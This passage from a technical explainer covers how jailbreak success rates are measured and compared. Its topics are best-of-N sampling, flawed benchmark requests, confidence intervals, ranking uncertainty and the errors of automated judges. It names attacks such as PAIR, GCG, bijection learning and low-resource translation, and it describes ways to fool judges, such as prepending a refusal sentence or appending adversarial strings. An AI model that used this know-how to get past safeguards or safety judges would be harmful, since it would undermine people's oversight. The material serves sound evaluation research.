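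The formula applies to a single request, and using a model's average rate across requests can give a badly wrong answer. A model that always answers 5 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 95 has an average rate of 5%. With that rate, the formula gives a 99% success rate per request after 100 attempts, but the true figure is still 5%.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal is trying to raise p, so the formula doesn't describe adaptive attacks. If a model is set to choose the most likely word every time, it will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt gains the attacker very little.

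*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the result is judged harmful in all k evaluations. If the evaluations are independent, p^k replaces the formula above. An attack that works half the time would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

In one set of experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one to count an attack as successful lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. This evidence is weak because the test set had only ten requests, and a single changed verdict could move a score by 10 points. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from inconsistency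 in the judge, not in the target model.

Counting a request as a success if any attempt works is useful when the concern is a patient attacker who needs only one answer. The stricter rule is better for testing whether an attack is reliable enough for other people to copy.

### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

Imagine two models and a long list of harmful requests. Model A has a 2% chance of answering on each attempt at any request. Model B always answers the same 5% of the requests and never answers the rest.

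| Attempts per request | Model A: requests answered at least once | Model B: requests answered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

A looks safer than B after one attempt, but worse from the third attempt on and far worse after 100. The success rate per attempt doesn't show this reversal, because it stays at 2% for A and 5% for B however many attempts the tester makes.

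Each ranking is correct for its number of attempts, so the tester has to decide how many attempts an attacker is likely to make. A customer whom the provider can cut off is likely to get fewer than someone with a downloaded copy of the model.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. One of the curve's two parameters, α, determines how fast the remaining requests give way. From results after n attempts, a tester can then predict the rate per request after a larger number N:

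ASR after N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If 40% of requests are still unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% will be unanswered after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. They tested three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, against the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini, and their predictions had an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's measured success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K for K attempts, had an average error of 12 points. When the attack randomly changed letters, this formula predicted 77% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the actual rate was 93%.

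The alternative fails because 100 attempts are too few to detect small chances of success. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts. The tester would then record its chance of success as zero and predict that it will never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The ranking of attacks can also reverse. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes worked less often than prompts from ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but by the 15th attempt the letter changes had the higher success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of two other attacks by changing how many responses each could draw and how one of them searched.

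A very large number of attempts can make models impossible to tell apart. After 1,000 attempts, the Jailbreak-R1 attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests to Llama and 99.97% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, according to the HarmBench judge. Testers can avoid this by publishing the full curve of success rate against number of attempts, or the number of attempts needed to reach a fixed rate. Feng and colleagues, using random letter changes, needed 484 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate on Llama.

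### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, in the way that a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for all patients with the disease. In their framework, three choices define that quantity:

- the success criterion, meaning exactly which responses count as undesirable;
- the distribution of requests that the test list is supposed to represent;
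- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and whether the attack was developed on the target itself.

They then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the scores must measure them accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would lack coherence, however many patients it enrolled. Precision alone isn't enough either, since a tester could define an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

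Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies settings such as the temperature without changing the request. Huang's team reported that it had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt.

For Generation Exploitation, the team drew 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge marked only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and drew a single response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response succeeds. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will almost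 always succeed at least once. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

To measure the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to every request under every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 climbed much more steeply as the temperature rose, so a persistent attacker would have got many more answers. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but moved others from practically zero to slightly above it, which made the model less like B and more like A in the example above.

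In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per request, but sent the unaltered requests, which served as the baseline, only once. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. When Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

The best attack in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't directly comparable, and few people would run a chatbot at a temperature of 2.0. But much of the apparent success of clever attacks may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any study counting the best of K attempts show that its attack beats K attempts with the plain request.

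The same mistake could distort a comparison of open-weight and commercial models. Extra responses are cheap on the tester's own hardware, whereas an API charges for each one, so the tester may be tempted to draw more from the open-weight model. If the published table shows only one ASR for each model, the open-weight model will look weaker partly because the tester made more attempts against it.

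### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any attack, the eight models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

The results seem to reflect harmless requests rather than very unsafe models. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these does not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

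Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests are worded as questions about whether the model "can" do something and give no details of the campaign. Given one for help with a high volume of campaign posts, Llama 3 replied with questions and wrote no posts. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

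Harmless requests can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a list of 100 requests contains 30 harmless ones. Model C refuses all 70 harmful requests and answers the 30 harmless ones, so its ASR is 30%. Model D answers 14 of the harmful requests and refuses everything else, so its ASR is 14%. D appears about twice as safe, although only D gave harmful answers.

The result of 0.83 for repeated requests has the same weakness, since it comes from the same list. The rise from 0.31 still shows that repetition can increase the success rate, but some of the responses counted as successes must be normal answers to ordinary questions.

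Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model might look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the list's requests about adult content are easier. Comparisons based on records of what real users ask would be more meaningful, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

### One attack, many settings

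Most attacks have settings that the tester can change, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the success rate for every setting tried, along with two summary measures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

Union Coverage = share of requests that at least one setting broke

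A Variant Sensitivity Measure near 0 means that an attack's settings perform about equally well, and one near 1 means that the best is far above the average. The tests used two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR had nine combinations of settings. Bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code, had 36. All the targets were small open-weight models.

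| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

Bijection learning's best result on Llama was a 17% success rate, but the attack succeeded on 43% of the requests under at least one setting, so the best result alone understates how many requests were vulnerable. The 81% figure for Mistral overstates how well the attack usually performs on that model, where the average was 16%. Within each attack, the models ranked in the same order on every success measure, so fuller reporting changed only the size of the gaps between them.

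The setting that reached 81% on Mistral leaves all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so the request isn't really in code. No setting that changed any letters succeeded on more than 28% of the requests. The high score seems to reflect how readily Mistral answers nearly plain requests more than the effect of the code.

Both summary measures depend on which settings the tester includes. Fifteen of the 36 settings never succeeded on Mistral. Without them, the mean success rate would be 27% and the Variant Sensitivity Measure would fall from 0.80 to 0.66. Union Coverage cannot fall as the tester adds settings, and using 36 settings gives the attacker 36 tries. To learn how much the variety of settings contributed, the researchers would have to compare Union Coverage with the success rate after 36 tries at the best setting.

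Union Coverage also differs from the success rate of the best single method across all requests, although papers have used the name "Top-1" for both measures. If each of three prompt templates succeeds on a different third of the requests, the best template scores 33% and Union Coverage is 100%. Union Coverage describes an attacker who can try every template, while the best template's score describes someone who copies a single template from a forum. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) scores methods individually, defining each jailbreak's success rate as the fraction of requests in a subject area for which it obtains a harmful response.

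### Whether a gap is larger than chance

Even a well-designed test uses a limited number of requests, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. A test that Cisco ran with the University of Pennsylvania in early 2025 shows how large this sampling error can be. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran an automatic attack on each. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, failed on all 50. OpenAI's closed o1 failed on 26%, which is 13 requests. (Cisco's description of the method calls the model o1-preview.)

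The press misread what the percentages counted. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts", and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that every jailbreak attempt on DeepSeek had succeeded. Cisco's score was the percentage of requests for which the attack found a jailbreak, and Cisco's account doesn't give the number of attempts that took.

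The textbook 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives an interval of 14% to 38% for o1. For DeepSeek it gives 100% to 100%, because p × (1 − p) is zero. That would mean 50 requests were enough to know with certainty how the model treats every other request. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is unreliable below a few hundred items even when the interval's width isn't zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

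They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The table applies it to four of Cisco's results. SecurityWeek reports 96% as the highest rate after DeepSeek's, and the Claude figure comes from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

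| Model | Requests broken, out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| Next highest after DeepSeek | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

The difference between o1 and DeepSeek is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of requests. The order of o1 and Claude is much less certain, and so is DeepSeek's position as the worst of the six models, which depends on two requests.

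### Comparing models on the same requests

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally robust. The tester should look at the difference directly, and if both models received the same requests, a paired comparison is usually the best way. It starts with the difference in outcome on each request, dᵢ, which is 1 if only the first model failed, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if they did the same. The standard error is then:

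SE = (standard deviation of the dᵢ) ÷ √n

Suppose model E fails on 20 of 100 requests and model F fails on 30 of the same requests. If F fails on everything that E does plus ten more, the 95% interval for the difference in their failure rates runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points. If only five of the failures are shared, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 and includes zero. Judging whether F is reliably worse therefore requires knowing how much the failures overlap, as well as the two failure rates.

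*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that testers publish these paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. Few readers can calculate these figures themselves, because doing so requires each model's result on every request. According to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), pairing can make a comparison several times more statistically powerful.

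Cisco's published totals are enough to show that some gaps between models are not statistically significant, assuming that every model received the same 50 requests. If two models are equally robust, then on any request where their results differ, either is equally likely to be the one that failed. Claude failed on five more requests than o1. The evidence of a real difference would be strongest if they differed on exactly five requests and Claude failed on all of them. Even then, all five would go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time, so the gap cannot meet the usual 5% standard. DeepSeek and the model with the next highest attack success rate differed on two requests, and both would go the same way by chance half the time.

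A larger test could have detected the gap between o1 and Claude if it was real. Without pairing, Cisco would have needed roughly 330 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 36%. HarmBench's full set of 400 text requests would have been enough.

Running the whole list also changes what the score describes. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A score from all 400 requests has no sampling error as a measure of performance on HarmBench itself. But a buyer cares about requests that aren't on the list, and the 400 are a non-random sample of that wider universe.

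### Related requests and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that results are independent. Test lists often contain several requests about the same subject, or several versions of one request, and a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. Applying the 11 attacks in AILuminate's jailbreak results to all 264 of its requests would produce 2,904 prompts. At an ASR of 20%, a tester who treated them all as independent would report a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. If the 11 versions of each request always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be 4.8 points, and the actual margin is somewhere between the two.

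Clustered standard errors deal with this by adding a term for results that belong together:

SE (clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if request i succeeded and 0 if it didn't, ȳ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different requests in the same group. If results within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to more than two models. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives misleading intervals when the test is small, and they prefer a Bayesian model in that case. Another common remedy is to resample whole groups at random, keeping all versions of a request together, and measure how much the score varies.

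*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

The model's randomness is another source of error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that classifying prompts as refused or answered from a single response gets 7.6% of them wrong. It recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

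Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12 to 58% of responses were identical when the researchers repeated a run at temperature zero. The computer processes prompts in batches, and small differences in the order of arithmetic can change a word, after which the rest of the answer diverges. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts flipped, though the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Cisco also used a temperature of zero, to make its results reproducible. That setting mostly shows a model's most likely response, so it can miss requests that would succeed once in every 50 or 100 tries at ordinary temperatures.

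Extra responses reduce only part of the error. For n independent requests with K responses each, the variance of the average rate per attempt is roughly:

(variance between requests + average variance within a request ÷ K) ÷ n

Model B in the earlier example always treats a given request the same way, so its variance within a request is zero. Repeating a request 100 times would give the tester no more information than making it once, so only new requests would make the score more precise.

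### Uncertain ranks

A league table gives each model a single position, even when the data can't separate it from its neighbours. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models statistically unresolved if the interval for the difference between them includes zero. Counting the resolved comparisons gives a range of possible ranks for each model:

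best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are clearly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number that are clearly worse

In a table of ten models, one with three clearly better rivals and four clearly worse ones could be anywhere from fourth to sixth.

The threshold for calling one model clearly more robust than another has to account for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally robust and the tester accepted a 5% risk of error on each pair, the comparison would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of pairs grows.

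They tried the method on 15 models' accuracy scores on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had only one possible rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. In virology, nearly all the models were indistinguishable.

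Both analyses used the same scores, but the narrow ranges apply to that set of questions and wordings, while the wider ones apply to new subjects. Testers face the same choice with harmful requests. A tester who wants to claim that one model resists attacks better in general, including on hazards not on the list, should treat the hazard categories as the sample. AILuminate's jailbreak test has only 11 hazards, so this analysis would probably be unable to separate most closely ranked models.

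In very large tests, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest deciding in advance how big a gap would matter, for example 2 percentage points, and then testing whether the real gap exceeds it. *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly tests a jailbreak against a set success rate before accepting it as universal, and limits the risks of accepting a weak jailbreak and of missing a strong one.

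## Judging responses: refusal, usefulness and errors that differ by model

A confidence interval shows how much an attack success rate might change with different requests, but it assumes that the judge classified every response correctly. Judges make many mistakes, and they can make more on one model's responses than on another's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on 596 responses, 45% of which people had already labelled harmful. Its figures imply that the judges would have reported success rates of 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%.

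### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it receives | What it decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The response | Whether a stock refusal phrase appears | Counts nonsense as a success |
| Trained classifier | Usually the request and the response | Whether the response resembles the harmful examples in its training | Errs on unfamiliar kinds of response |
| Language model with instructions | The request, the response and a set of criteria | Whatever the criteria ask | Reacts to style, such as an opening apology |
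| People | The request, the response and guidelines | Whatever the guidelines ask | High cost, fatigue and differing guidelines |

A word-list judge searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It doesn't take the request into account, so it would count a soup recipe as a successful answer to a request for a fraudulent email. It can also miss real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a word list gave a persuasion attack a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge put the rate as high as 43%, even on GPT models.

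Researchers can judge responses with a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled responses, such as HarmBench's Llama 2 13B, or with a general-purpose language model that is given written criteria. Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three small language models. In the table, false alarms lower a judge's precision and missed harmful responses lower its recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
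|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The comparison favours the classifier, because its developers assembled these responses to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the language models, which may explain some of their low recall. GPT-5 mini, a newer commercial model, did better in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), wrongly flagging 5% of responses and missing 23%. The researchers had to exclude judges that systematically refused to classify harmful text.

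Small changes in style can mislead a language-model judge. Gao added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. The three language-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed fewer than 1%. A model that apologises before complying could therefore look much safer than one that complies at once. However, Gao also used the classifier's published weights to find strings of characters that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts when added to the response.

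Human labels are the usual standard for checking other judges, but they depend on the guidelines labellers are given. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance (level 3) and above as harmful. Its labellers assessed compliance, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. A study of how much help an attacker gets might label the same code harmless.

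People make some of the same mistakes as machines. Two annotators in Gao's study agreed on 75 of 80 responses. In two of the five disagreements, the added refusal had misled one annotator.

Combining several automated judges doesn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor useful

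Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets something useful. In their StrongREJECT test, a language model reads the request and the response and decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no). It also rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The program converts those two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates:

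score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets a score of (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

The need for such a score became clear when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce other researchers' well-known finding that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The model responded, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

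One explanation is that attacks make models less capable as well as more willing. Souly and colleagues tested this with 37 attacks. They first applied the attacks to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could change. They then applied the attacks to harmless MMLU questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

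Judges that ignore quality can rank attacks badly. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 responses and compared their ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge based on a word list overestimated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank higher the attacks that people considered weaker. StrongREJECT had an average error of 0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.85. HarmBench's classifier did about as well, with an average error of 0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.82.

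The same problem affects comparisons of models. Suppose a tester disguises 100 harmful requests in a code. A strong model decodes all of them, refuses 70 and gives useful answers to 30. A weak model never refuses, but it decodes only 10 requests and answers the rest with nonsense.

| Judge | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30% | 100% |
| Usefulness score | 30% | 10% |

The usefulness score better measures how much help an attacker would get today. But the weak model's 10% doesn't mean its developer trained it to refuse. If a later version could decode the requests and still never refused, its score would rise to 100%. Testers often compare small open-weight models with much larger commercial ones, so they need to report refusal and usefulness separately.

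Usefulness is also the wrong criterion for some harms. A threatening letter can frighten its recipient even if it is badly written. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a definition of success that suits instructions for a crime may not suit harassment.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The attacks were:

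- translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic;
- a nested science-fiction story;
- examples of earlier compliance;
- persuasion;
- repeated rewording;
- PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt;
- two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN.

The results were judged with a word list, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions.

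Translation had a success rate of 96.0% under the word list, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. It ranked first among the attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Much of the difference comes from responses that neither refuse the request nor help with it. In 31 of its 50 final responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English.

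Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier was far more lenient than the StrongREJECT-style judge on translation, but much stricter on the science-fiction story and persuasion. It gave the story a success rate of 0%, against 37.3% from the StrongREJECT-style judge, and persuasion 6.7%, against 52.7%. No single adjustment would therefore make the two judges agree.

Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' results over the eight attacks gives these success rates for each model:

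| Model | Word list | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

The models rank in the same order under all three judges, but the gaps between them vary considerably. Qwen3 appears 29 points less safe than Llama 2 under the word list, but only 3 points less safe under the classifier.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the word list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some responses that passed the word list were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

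Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. After 50 harmless responses to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that samples very many responses had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

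Nguyen and colleagues used only three small models and 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Some attacks had more attempts than others. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels for this task, and the researchers also used it to write the persuasive prompts and guide PAIR, which may have favoured those attacks. The study included no commercial models, so its results are evidence about judges, not about the gap between open and closed models.

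### Errors that differ between models

A judge's mistakes matter most for a comparison when they affect the models unequally. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect with three quantities:

- a is the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really are harmful;
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags (the same as recall);
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags.

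The judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful responses, which make up a fraction a of the total. It also flags a fraction FPR of the rest, which make up 1 − a. Adding the two gives the success rate that the tester can expect to report:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses.

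| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

Model H looks 14 points less safe than model G, although the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. The judge misses more of G's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of H's harmless ones. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each model wouldn't reveal the problem.

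Similar errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, a mistake that was rare with other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Changing the judge can therefore reverse the order of two models, although Nguyen and colleagues saw no reversal.

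Schwinn and colleagues measured differences between models directly, using 6,642 human-labeled responses. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B but reached 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because the researchers had balanced harmful and harmless responses.

These figures measure a judge's accuracy only on responses that another automated judge had already flagged, because the researchers saved money by having people label only those. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The results show that difficulty varies by model, but all four models were open-weight. The researchers excluded commercial ones partly because submitting harmful text for judging often led providers to suspend their accounts. It is still unknown whether judges err more on responses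 from commercial models than on those from open-weight models.

### Correcting the score

If the tester knows the judge's error rates for a model, rearranging the formula recovers the true success rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for model G and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for model H, so the false gap disappears.

To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of each model's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The tester then counts how many of the harmful and harmless ones the judge flagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. They also give a formula for its uncertainty. With n judged responses, m₁ labelled harmful responses and m₀ labelled harmless ones, the standard error is approximately:

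SE = √[ASR(1 − ASR) ÷ n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ m₀] ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each model, each corrected rate would still have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the difference between G and H would have a margin of about 13 points. These margins already assume an unlimited number of judged responses, so only more human labels could reduce them.

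Labelling only one model's responses and using the resulting error rates for both saves money, but it can widen the false gap between the models. Applying G's rates to H gives (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 73%, which would increase the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, though on exam questions and not jailbreaks. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

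| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction produced a wrong result with high statistical confidence, and the separate correction's estimate was too uncertain to be useful. Another method adjusts the average human label using the judge's verdicts on more responses. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

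The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a judge flags 55% of harmful responses and 45% of harmless ones, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's two rates differed by only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. A small sample of labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative.

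The labelled sample also has to resemble the responses in the test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) took its error rates from a separate sample, so the researchers had to assume that those rates also applied to the test responses. For jailbreaks, a tester would want labels for each attack as well as each model, since a judge that is accurate on role-play may fail on translated text.

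Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. It would give 38% for model G and 45% for model H, both below the true 50%. The method is reasonable for a judge that misses very little, such as the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, but not for one with low recall.

### Family, length and blank replies

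Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that language models can favour their own output. This could affect Nguyen and colleagues' study, in which Qwen3-30B judged Qwen3 8B. But judges don't always favour related models. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma 4 judge scored Gemma 3 as 11.5 points behind Qwen when it was actually ahead. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge from the same vendor as one of four models found almost identical bias for that model and the other three.

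In a jailbreak test, a judge model's favouritism towards its own family might make a related model look less safe. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more convincing answers, so a judge that rates its own family's answers as more convincing would raise that family's attack success rate.

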